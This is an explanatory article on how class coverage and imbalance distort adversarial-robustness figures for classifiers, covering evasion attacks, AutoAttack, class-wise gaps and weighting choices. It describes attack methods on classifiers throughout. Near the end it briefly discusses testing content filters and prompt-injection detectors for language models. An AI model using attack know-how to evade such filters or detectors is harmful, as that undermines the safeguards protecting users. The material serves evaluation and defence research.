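# Class coverage and imbalance in evaluating the adversarial robustness of classifiers

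## How adversarial robustness is measured and where classes enter

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "ship" for a photograph. Its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep classifying inputs correctly when someone deliberately alters them to cause mistakes. To measure robustness, testers alter inputs whose correct class they already know and count how many the classifier still gets right. They usually publish the result as a single percentage.

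The robustness percentage is an average over the test examples, so classes with more examples affect it more. It gives no information about a class with no examples, and readers can't tell from the percentage alone that the class is missing. Class coverage (whether every class has test cases) and class imbalance (in what proportions the classes appear) therefore affect what the percentage means, especially because classifiers resist attack better on some classes than on others.

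### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although its true class has not changed. In its taxonomy, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), calls such attacks "evasion", meaning that the attacker modifies inputs after training while keeping them similar to the originals. Tampering with the training data is a separate problem, called poisoning.

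A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge and goal.

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. One common threat model lets the attacker change all of these numbers, but none by more than 8, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Researchers write this as an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, where ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") means the largest change to any single number. For an image x with true class y and a classifier f, a change δ succeeds if

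f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), the paper behind a public ranking of defended models, uses bounds small enough that no permitted change to an input should alter its true class. Without such bounds, an attacker could turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, and the test would unfairly count "dog" as a wrong answer.

Text needs a different rule. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the attacker may replace up to three words with near-synonyms. Changing "a slow, thoughtful film" to "a sluggish, thoughtful film" might change the prediction from positive to negative. Whether the altered review is still positive is a matter of judgement that no numerical bound can settle. The attacker also has to search differently. Pixel values vary continuously, as NIST notes, so an attacker can directly follow the classifier's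 gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each input value. Words are separate items chosen from a list, so the attacker has to try replacements.

The threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Croce and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model completely, which makes the test harsh.

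Attackers also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class. For example, someone who wants a driverless car to run a stop sign may not care what the car mistakes the sign for. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier predicts the wrong class that the attacker chose in advance. For the same image and the same bound, a targeted attack is never easier than an untargeted one, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success.

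### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Suppose a tester attacks 100 labelled examples, with this result:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 90 | 10 |
| After the attack | 54 | 46 |

Robust accuracy is the share of all source examples (the unaltered originals) that the classifier still gets right under attack. In the table it is 54/100, or 54%. The attack success rate is the share of source examples the classifier got right before the attack that it gets wrong afterwards. The classifier got 90 right before the attack and 36 of those wrong afterwards, so the rate is 36/90, or 40%.

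The difference lies in the ten examples that were wrong from the start. They lower robust accuracy and have no effect on the attack success rate. Testers count them as wrong after the attack as well, since an attacker could simply leave them alone. This gives a conversion:

attack success rate = 1 − (robust accuracy ÷ accuracy before the attack),

which in the table is 1 − 0.54/0.90 = 0.40. A reader who has only one of the two measures, and not the accuracy before the attack, cannot work out the other. A much worse classifier with 60 examples correct before the attack and 36 after it would have the same 40% attack success rate, but a robust accuracy of only 36%.

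Robust accuracy is the share of examples that the classifier gets right under every change the threat model allows. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is generally intractable. Testers run attacks instead, but a failed attack does not prove that no successful change exists. The measured value is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can overestimate it.

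*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to reduce this problem. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the pixels to increase the classifier's error and brings the image back inside the bound after each step. A third looks for the smallest change that changes the prediction. The last, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the classifier's output scores. An example counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

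Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. For one model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, AutoAttack gave 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues then lowered the figure to 7.4% by restarting Square Attack 30 times.

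### Why testers attack existing test data

Testers measure robustness on a collection of altered examples called an attack set. They nearly always make this set from existing labelled test data, for two practical reasons.

Robustness tests usually alter existing labelled images, for two reasons. First, counting errors requires knowing the right answer, and a small enough change leaves the true class intact, so the altered image can keep its source's label. Second, the usual attacks need a starting point. A limit of 8 per colour value only makes sense relative to an original image, and projected gradient descent begins at that image or at a random point close to it. The original need not come from a benchmark, however. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) noted in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* that they took their originals from a dataset for convenience and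 that any sample would serve.

Most of this work uses the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes of small colour images, such as cats and trucks, with 1,000 test images per class. The most widely used version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs, with 50 validation images per class that researchers normally use as the test set.

The CIFAR-10 test set and the ImageNet validation set are both balanced, but testers often attack only part of a set because attacks take computing time. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a single graphics processor, which took 11.8 hours for one CIFAR-10 model and 15.1 hours for another. Robust models take longest because AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and drops each example once an attack succeeds. Croce and colleagues judged it infeasible to evaluate on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so they used a fixed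 random subset of 5,000, an average of five per class. Croce and Hein had earlier used 1,000 ImageNet images, an average of one per class.

Testing on a small subset of images can change the result considerably. In the *RobustBench* documentation, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate an evaluation on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classified 46 of them correctly before the attack. A first attack broke 19 of the 46 and a second broke one more, which left 26. Robust accuracy was thus 26/50, or 52%, and the attack success rate was 20/46, or about 43%. The same model's published robust accuracy is 59.53%, measured with the full AutoAttack, which is stronger than the two attacks in the demonstration and should have produced a lower figure. The gap of seven and a half points therefore comes from which 50 images were used.

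### RobustBench in 2026

Most models that do well in such tests do so because of adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. Croce and Hein found that the most robust defences in their comparison were all variants of this method.

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended models that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It uses the 8/255 bound for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It excludes some kinds of model that standard attacks cannot test reliably, such as those whose outputs vary randomly between runs.

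In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench listed 98 defended models. A few entries give the range:

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0% |

None of the 98 dates from after 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 186 defended models taken from four RobustBench rankings in July 2026, and its CIFAR-10 models also date from 2024 or earlier. Bunzel still describes AutoAttack as widely accepted. Bunzel names a different CIFAR-10 model as the most robust, at 75.28%, but that is its score under AutoAttack alone. RobustBench places this model second because it ranks models by the lowest score anyone has obtained, and a further attack cut this one's to 73.10%.

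RobustBench's ImageNet ranking is also incomplete. In May 2026 the best entry in the software documentation had a robust accuracy of 59.68%, but the list omitted AdvXL. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported that AdvXL beat the previous ImageNet record under AutoAttack by 11.4 percentage points. RobustBench is therefore a better guide to how the field tests its models than to the best result available in late 2026.

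The ranking has no column for results by class. Each robust accuracy in it is one number for all 10 classes, or all 1,000.

### Source classes and target classes

In a robustness test, the source class is the true class of the example being attacked, and the target class is the wrong class the attack tries to make the classifier predict. If an attacker wants the classifier to call a cat image a dog, the source class is "cat" and the target class is "dog". The reverse attack, from dog to cat, is a separate test and may give a different result.

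Papernot and colleagues tested classes as both sources and targets on a network that reads handwritten digits. They tried to turn each of 10,000 test images into each of the nine other digits, making 90,000 attempts, and repeated this with two further sets of 10,000. They counted an attempt as successful only if the network gave the intended digit, which is a stricter standard than misclassification. About 97% of attempts succeeded, with changes to an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. Failure rates varied by class. Images of a 1 were easy to turn into other digits, but other digits were very hard to turn into a 1. A tester who recorded only source classes would have marked 1 as a weak class and missed that it was among the hardest targets.

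With K classes, each can be the source and each of the other K − 1 can be the target, so a complete test covers K(K − 1) ordered pairs. CIFAR-10 has 10 × 9 = 90 pairs, and attacking every test image towards every wrong class takes 90,000 targeted attacks, which is feasible. ImageNet has 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 pairs, and doing the same for its 50,000 validation images would take almost 50 million attacks.

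No one routinely tests every pair of source and target classes. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, so it does not need to try each one. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only nine wrong classes per image, which is all of them on CIFAR-10 but fewer than one in a hundred on ImageNet. A published ImageNet figure therefore covers only a small part of the possible pairs, and it rests on a few images from each source class.

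## How much robustness differs between classes

Overall robust accuracy is a weighted average of the robust accuracies of the individual classes. If r_k is the robust accuracy for source class k, then

robust accuracy = the sum, over all classes, of (class k's share of the attack set × r_k).

r_k varies a great deal between classes. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the best and the worst class is often close to 50 percentage points. If r_k were the same for every class, the shares would not matter, and a tester could attack only ships and still get the right figure for all classes.

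### The first studies

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training, and attacked both versions with projected gradient descent (PGD) under the 8/255 bound. The table gives the results for the two classes with the highest errors after ordinary training and the two with the lowest.

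| Source class | Accuracy without attack, ordinary training | Accuracy without attack, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 0% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 0% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 0% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 0% | 65.7% |

The ordinary network had no robustness in any class, so there was no gap between classes under attack. Adversarial training created one by improving robustness far more for cars than for cats. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 23.5 points for cats but only 4.3 for cars.

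These four classes show why the class mix matters. The same network has a robust accuracy of 44% on an attack set with equal numbers of each class, 55% if the set is 40% cars, 40% ships, 10% cats and 10% dogs, and 33% if the proportions of vehicles and animals are swapped.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently found the same thing in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. After ordinary training, their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 83.7% of unaltered cat images, compared with 92.9% of images across all classes. After adversarial training, its average accuracy under attack was 48.8%, and its accuracy on cats, again the weakest class, was more than 30 points lower, at under 19%.

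They also checked whether the pattern depended on details of the network or its training. For each network, they listed how far each class's accuracy on unaltered images was above or below the average, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns match exactly. On CIFAR-10, the similarity between different network designs was always above 0.93. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay had even less effect, with similarities above 0.97. The same classes tend to be weak across networks, which suggests the cause is in the data.

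Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to six datasets in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*. They measured the gap between the best and worst class both on unaltered images after ordinary training and under a PGD attack after adversarial training.

| Dataset | Gap without attack, ordinary training (points) | Gap under attack, adversarial training (points) |
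|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 5.5 | 37.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 | 52.8 |
| STL-10 (10 classes, similar to CIFAR-10) | 36.1 | 51.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet | 68.0 | 78.0 |

The accuracy gap between classes is larger under attack on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 it grows almost fivefold. On ImageNet it is already 68 points without an attack, and the attack adds only ten. The gap on MNIST is small because the network still classifies more than 95% of all digits correctly under attack, which leaves little room for classes to differ.

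For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Tian and colleagues plotted 12 randomly chosen classes, and the gaps in the table agree with those plots. The gaps across all 100 or 1,000 classes may therefore be larger.

### Weak attacks hide part of the gap

Tian and colleagues also attacked a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in several ways. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples for a different network and reuses them on the target. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step along the gradient. PGD takes 20 small steps in this test.

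| Attack | All classes | Automobile | Cat | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 80.2% | 87.7% | 68.3% | 19.4 |
| FGSM | 65.5% | 81.2% | 41.5% | 39.7 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 52.1% | 71.6% | 25.3% | 46.3 |

Someone who used only the transfer attack would report a gap of 19 points for a network whose real gap is at least 46.

Tian and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that stronger attacks gain mainly on the classes that are already vulnerable. Between FGSM and PGD, the four weakest classes (cat, deer, dog and bird) lost 14.3 points on average and the other six lost 12.7. Cat lost 16.2 points and automobile 9.6, but frog and ship, which are not weak classes, lost 16.5 and 15.4. The difference is clearer as a share of each class's FGSM score, of which cat lost 39%, ship 20% and automobile 12%.

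A modified version of the PGD attack gives better evidence. PGD follows the gradient of the classifier's confidence, which provides little direction when several classes have similar confidence. Tian and colleagues multiplied the classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them to confidences, which exaggerates the differences between classes and gives the attack a clearer direction.

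Against a defence called hypersphere embedding, which produces unusually even confidences, the attack reduced overall robust accuracy by 10.3 points compared with ordinary PGD. Robust accuracy fell from 47.9% to 23.0% for deer and from 34.5% to 17.6% for cat, but by only 3.6 points for horse. On a network with standard adversarial training, the same attack lowered the overall figure by only 0.3 points. The amount of vulnerability that a weak attack misses therefore depends on the defence.

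This is probably because more images from weak classes are close to the decision boundary, where the prediction changes, so a slightly better search for adversarial examples is enough to push them over it. A weak attack therefore often overestimates the robustness of the worst classes the most.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Defences have improved since the first studies, but the gap between classes remains. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested an adversarially trained 18-layer network under PGD and measured accuracy of 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats. This 50.7-point gap is similar to those from 2020 and 2021.

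In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested stronger networks, which other researchers had trained with at least a million extra images from a generative model. They used AutoAttack with a perturbation bound of 8/255 and reported worst-class robust accuracy, the lowest robust accuracy of any class.

| Dataset | Average without attack | Worst class without attack | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
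|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 75.4% | 63.3% | 35.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 65.2% | 26.0% | 31.3% | 0% |

The extra training data appears to help weak classes too. In the same paper, a smaller CIFAR-10 network with plain adversarial training has an average robust accuracy of 47.4%, and 12.9% in its worst class. The network trained with extra data is about 16 points higher on average and 22 points higher in its worst class, but its worst class is still 28 points below its average.

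Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 50 test images in each. The 0% means that in at least one class, AutoAttack made the network misclassify every image it had originally classified correctly. With only 50 images, the true rate could still be a few per cent. But readers could not tell from the 31.3% average that the attack had left any class with no correctly classified images.

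Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured the standard deviation of the error rate across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. This describes how far a class typically is from the average, rather than how the best and worst classes perform. They used a 50-layer network and a 40-step PGD attack bounded at 0.03, close to 8/255.

| Training | Average robust accuracy | Standard deviation across classes under attack (points) | Standard deviation without attack (points) |
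|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.9% | 4.7 | 15.7 |
| Adversarial | 29.7% | 15.8 | 17.8 |

The ordinary network has low accuracy under attack on all classes, so its classes differ little. Adversarial training raises the average accuracy under attack and widens the differences between classes. Because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points here, so most of the observed 15.8 points reflects real differences. The ordinary network shows almost the same spread on unaltered images, so large class differences on ImageNet also occur without an attack.

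Amerehi and Healy also trained a version whose labels record whether an image has been altered. Its average robust accuracy was 67.3%, more than double, while the standard deviation barely changed, at 15.3. The 67.3% is hard to believe because the best ImageNet entry in the RobustBench documentation reaches 59.68% under a perturbation bound about half as large, and Amerehi and Healy did not run AutoAttack. A stronger attack would probably lower the average and could also change the spread.

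The least robust classes are fairly consistent across networks. Tian and colleagues combined four defences with five attacks on CIFAR-10, and in all 20 combinations automobile was the most robust class and cat the least. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) found that cat was the weakest class in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 models, using a score based on mathematical guarantees rather than attacks.

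All of these results come from image classifiers, many of them trained on CIFAR-10. They do not show how large the gap is for text classifiers or vision-language models, which process images and text together.

### Why some classes are weaker

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that less robust classes closely resemble another class. When an attack on a CIFAR-10 cat image succeeds, the classifier most often labels it a dog. Tian and colleagues found that such confusions usually go both ways, between classes that look alike or belong to the same broad group. On STL-10, attacks almost never made the classifier label a dog as a truck.

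They tested the idea by removing the neighbouring class. In their CIFAR-10 test, the attack made the network classify 200 cat images as dogs. They then deleted all the dogs from the training data, retrained the network and repeated the attack. This time, the network classified 119 of the 200 cats correctly. Some of the recovery may be because a nine-class task is easier than a ten-class one, but the effect is large for removing one class.

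In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues kept all ten classes but reduced the weight training gave to the robustness of dogs from 6 to 0.5. Robust accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs and rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats. The two classes share a region of the input space, so moving the boundary between them makes one more robust at the expense of the other.

Classes can also be close for reasons unrelated to the animals. Tian and colleagues replaced the background of all 1,000 cat test images with plain white. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while accuracy without an attack rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. Part of the weakness of "cat" on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from the backgrounds in its photos, and it might not carry over to other cat pictures.

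Xu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that adversarial training gives up accuracy on classes that are already hard to classify without an attack. They proved a version of this for two classes and a linear classifier. Both classes form bell-shaped clouds, but one is more spread out, so the boundary with the lowest average error misclassifies more of its examples. An attacker who can shift every value by ε in effect brings the two clouds closer together. The best boundary then moves towards the harder class, which misclassifies some hard examples but correctly classifies a larger number of easy ones.

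For example, suppose each input is a single number. The hard class has mean +2 and standard deviation 2, the easy class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and both are equally common. The attacker can shift any input by 1. The best boundary is at −0.34 without an attack and at +0.24 with one.

| Boundary | Attack | Hard-class error | Easy-class error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 (ordinary training) | No | 12% | 5% | 8% |
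| −0.34 (ordinary training) | Yes | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| +0.24 (adversarial training) | Yes | 35% | 11% | 23% |

Adversarial training lowers the average error under attack by two points but raises the hard class's error by ten points. The effect is less extreme in real networks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 17 points for cats and by far more for cars.

A class's error on unaltered images roughly predicts whether it will be weak under attack, but not how weak. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary training left cats and dogs with nearly the same error on unaltered images (11.3% and 10.0%), but after adversarial training, dogs had almost twice the robust accuracy of cats. The ranking also depends on how the image is altered. Benz and colleagues found that cat was the weakest class under attack, but dog was the weakest under most natural corruptions, such as frost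 or pixelation. The effect of a class's difficulty is also hard to separate from the effect of its closeness to another class, because a class with a close neighbour is usually hard to classify. Closeness has stronger support, since Tian and colleagues changed it directly and saw robustness change.

The gap between classes also depends on how much the attacker can change the inputs. In the example with two classes, using the best boundary in each case, the gap is 7 points with no attack, 14 points if the attacker can shift inputs by 0.5, and 24 points if the shift can be 1. The gap cannot grow forever, because a large enough change would cause every example in both classes to be misclassified.

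Jin and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They trained the same 18-layer design for two threat models: the usual 8/255 bound and an ℓ2 bound, which limits the overall size of the change across all pixels and proved a milder test. The worst class was 34 points below the average under the 8/255 bound and 25 points below it under the ℓ2 bound. Because the bounds differ in kind as well as in strength, this is only weak evidence about the effect of the bound's size. However, a gap measured under one threat model may not hold under another.

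Unequal training data cannot explain the gap on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of training images in every class, but it can add to the gap on other datasets. Benz and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both note that classifiers tend to be less accurate on classes with few training examples. A class that is both rare and similar to a common one could therefore be weak for two reasons.

### Training methods that help the weakest class

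Several training methods give weak classes more weight to narrow the gap. This changes the classifier and therefore its r_k, whereas reweighting test results changes only the average computed from them.

Fair Robust Learning, the method of Xu and colleagues, starts from an adversarially trained network and regularly checks each class's error on held-out images. If a class's error exceeds the average by more than a set margin, the method gives that class more weight. It can also allow larger changes to that class's images during training. The larger changes matter because extra weight alone did not work well. When Xu and colleagues increased the weight on robustness for deer, fewer correctly classified deer were vulnerable to attack, but the network misclassified more unaltered deer.

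Worst-class adversarial training (WAT) continually shifts weight towards whichever class performs worst. Class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA) adjusts the size of the training attack separately for each class. Jin and colleagues compared both with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. They used the same 18-layer network design on CIFAR-10 and tested with AutoAttack.

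| Training | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.1% | 20.7% |
| TRADES with CFA | 50.1% | 26.5% |
| TRADES with WAT | 46.2% | 30.7% |

WAT raised robust accuracy by 10 points in the worst class but lowered the average by about 3. CFA produced a smaller gain in the worst class and did not lower average robust accuracy, although its accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 2 points.

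The trade-off between the worst class and the average also depends on the starting network. In another of Jin and colleagues' tests, Fair Robust Learning raised one network's worst class from 23.2% to 35.4% and lowered its average by 2.5 points. On a second network with a higher average, the method lowered the average by almost 10 points and raised the worst class by only 2.

One reason such methods fall short, according to Jin and colleagues, is that the class with the lowest robust accuracy on the training images may not have the lowest on the test images. A method that chooses its weights from training results can therefore help the wrong class. For the same reason, a tester needs separate test images from every class to find the weakest one.

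## Choosing which classes the result should speak for

Before drawing any examples, testers need to decide how much each class should count, because robustness differs so much between classes. The reference mix is the set of class weights, p_k for class k, that the published result should represent. The weights add up to 1 and replace the classes' shares of the attack set in the weighted average that gives overall robust accuracy.

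The table describes an example classifier with four classes, A to D. It lists each class's share of the inputs the classifier receives in use, along with the class's true robust accuracy. This is the value that unlimited test examples and a perfect attack would produce.

| Class | Share in use | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% |
| B | 30% | 60% |
| C | 20% | 40% |
| D | 10% | 10% |

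The next table applies five reference mixes to this classifier. In the cost row, an error on class D is assumed to do five times as much damage as an error on any other class. In the attacker row, attackers are assumed to use the four classes in the proportions shown.

| Reference mix | A | B | C | D | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met in use | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 55% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 45% |
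| Cost of error | 29% | 21% | 14% | 36% | 42% |
| Attacker's choice | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Worst class alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |

All five results are correct, so a tester who chose the weights after seeing the results could report anything from 10% to 55% for the same model. The choice of weights can also change which of two models looks better. A second classifier with robust accuracies of 60, 50, 50 and 40% scores 53% on the class mix seen in use, slightly below the first classifier, but it scores higher than the first on each of the other four mixes.

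### The mix met in use and equal weights

Weighting classes by how often they occur in use is appropriate when the attacker cannot choose the class, as when someone tampers with a camera that photographs whatever passes. The result is then the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier would still get right if someone attacked all of them. But common classes dominate this result. If class D's robust accuracy fell from 10% to zero, the result would fall by only one point, to 54%.

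In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) give an example from malware detection, though without adversarial attacks. They combined 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets, and built a second dataset in which the malware also came from Google Play. A detector called Drebin caught 96.4% of the malware in the first dataset and 84.6% in the second. Its accuracy over all apps fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten in every eleven apps were harmless.

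The share of each class in real use can also be hard to find out. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, used the term "spatial bias" for results distorted by an unrealistic ratio of malicious to harmless software. In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) require the share of malware in a test set to be as close as possible to the share in the wild. For Android, they found estimates of 6%, 8%, 6 to 10%, and 16.3%, depending on the source and year, and chose 10%. They warn against treating 10% as a general standard. For example, most Android apps are harmless, but most web addresses in software download events are malicious.

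The shares also change over time, partly because attackers change their behaviour. A tester who uses this mix should therefore give the source and date of the shares, and check how much the result changes under other plausible shares.

Weighting classes equally requires no such estimate, and it keeps results on common classes from masking those on rare ones. The full CIFAR-10 test set is balanced, so the robust accuracy usually published for it is an equal-weight average by default.

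On less balanced data, testers have to choose how much each class counts toward the result. For models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, chose balanced accuracy as their main measure. This is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, so a model that gave everyone the same label would score 50%, however rare high earners were. Under attack, the balanced accuracy of a simple model with ordinary training fell from 76.5% to 64.1%.

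But an equal-weight average depends on how the designers defined the classes. Suppose they split class A into two classes, each with a robust accuracy of 70%. The average rises from 45% to 50%, although the classifier resists attack no better. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so dogs get more than a tenth of the weight. Arp and colleagues also warn that equal weights for classes can overestimate small classes, and that equal weights for examples can underestimate them.

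Equal class weights are a reasonable default for comparing training methods on a benchmark, where there are no real-world class frequencies to match. They are harder to justify for a deployed system whose users encounter some classes far more often than others.

### Costs, attackers and the worst class

Some errors do more damage than others. To account for this, a tester can multiply each class's share in use by a score for the damage an error on it does, then rescale the results to add up to 1. In the example, class D has a share of 10% and a damage score of 5, so before rescaling it counts as 50 against 40 for class A.

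How serious each error is is a matter of judgement, and the result can be sensitive to that judgement. If an error on class D counts twice as much as an error on any other class, the result in the example is 51%. If it counts ten times as much, the result is 34%. The seriousness of an error also depends on the application. *Adversarial classification* (2018) notes that blocking a genuine email is usually worse than letting spam through, whereas *ExpGuard* (2026), on content filters for finance, health care and law, treats missed harmful content as the most critical error.

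One weight per class may not be enough either, because the damage can depend on which wrong answer the classifier gives. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a "give way" sign will slow down, but it may not if it mistakes the stop sign for a speed limit. The tester then needs a weight for each pair of source and target classes, and targeted attacks to measure how often each error can be caused.

A class mix based on attackers' behaviour is more realistic when attackers can choose what to submit. An attacker who knows the example classifier well and wants any error at all will use class D every time, and the classifier will resist only 10% of the attacks. An attacker who needs to disguise inputs of class C faces a robust accuracy of 40%, whatever the robust accuracy on the other classes.

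Records of past attacks can supply the weights, but they include only the attacks that someone noticed. Attackers may also switch to another class once a developer strengthens the one they were using.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest that lets the attacker choose the class. The attacker may submit any image that human judges agree is clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle. A single confident error breaks the defence, so the ratio of birds to bicycles does not affect the result.

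Worst-class robust accuracy is the most cautious choice. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component, so in the example every reference mix gives at least 10%. It is therefore useful when nobody can predict which classes attackers will use.

Worst-class robust accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a model on its own, and is more useful alongside an average. A classifier with a robust accuracy of 12% in every class would score higher on this measure than the example classifier, despite being far worse on A, B and C. The measure is also calculated from the examples of a single class, so chance affects it more than it affects an average.

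For a security claim, results on the least robust class or on a documented attacker mix of classes are usually more relevant than results on the class mix seen in ordinary use, because an attacker who can choose the class has no reason to follow that mix.

### When only one class needs attacking

Leaving a class out of the attack set is sometimes correct. A spammer wants a filter to accept spam as genuine mail and normally gains nothing by making genuine mail look like spam.

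*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) defines a threat model for this situation, in which one class is "sensitive" and the attacker only tries to move inputs out of it. Its further examples are malware, malicious network traffic, hate speech and financial fraud. The attacker always tries to get a harmful input classified as harmless, so the harmful class has a weight of 100% in the reference mix.

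Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, altered only spam and measured how much more of it the filters missed. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, attacked all ten classes of handwritten digits but altered only the spam in a set of text messages. Both choices make sense, because any digit might be worth disguising as another.

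A tester who gives a harmless class a weight of zero should say so. Such a class is different from an empty class, which should count towards the result but has no examples in the attack set. Readers cannot assume that testers have thought this through. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found an inappropriate threat model, at least in part, in more than half of them.

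Even a single harmful class often raises the question of how to weight the inputs within it, because "harmful" covers many kinds. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for conversations with AI assistants that covers 14 categories of harm. At a setting that flagged at most 5% of harmless requests, the filter caught 78.6% of harmful requests overall, but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. These tests included no adversarial changes. In a robustness test, evaluators would still have to decide how much each category should count, since a large number of easy cases in one category could hide a weakness in another.

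### What a test on harmful inputs alone misses

A filter that blocks everything has perfect robust accuracy on harmful inputs. Pfrommer and colleagues note that a developer can likewise make their classifier immune to attacks on the sensitive class by moving its decision threshold far enough, but it then gets every input of the other class wrong. They therefore compared models at thresholds where accuracy on unaltered inputs was the same for both classes. As a different safeguard, Brown and colleagues' contest requires a model to classify at least 80% of a set of unaltered images correctly, while allowing it to abstain when it is unsure.

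Testers of content filters need to measure false alarms, which are harmless inputs flagged as harmful. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows why with three filters. In one set of tests, two of them blocked none of 100 harmful inputs and none of 200 harmless ones, so they were not telling the two classes apart. Half of the harmless inputs were ordinary and half were deliberately difficult.

The third filter blocked 99 of 100 harmful inputs. It blocked at most 14% of ordinary harmless inputs, but roughly four in five of the difficult harmless ones. *Omni-UBench* (2026) warns that a high safety score can come from indiscriminate blocking.

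The choice of harmless inputs also matters. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. The table shows the results for their best detector, averaged over five training runs.

| Inputs | Flagged as attacks |
|---|---|
| Deliberately disguised attacks | 98.7% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 1.2% |
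| Harmless prompts on security-related topics, from public collections | 31.4% |

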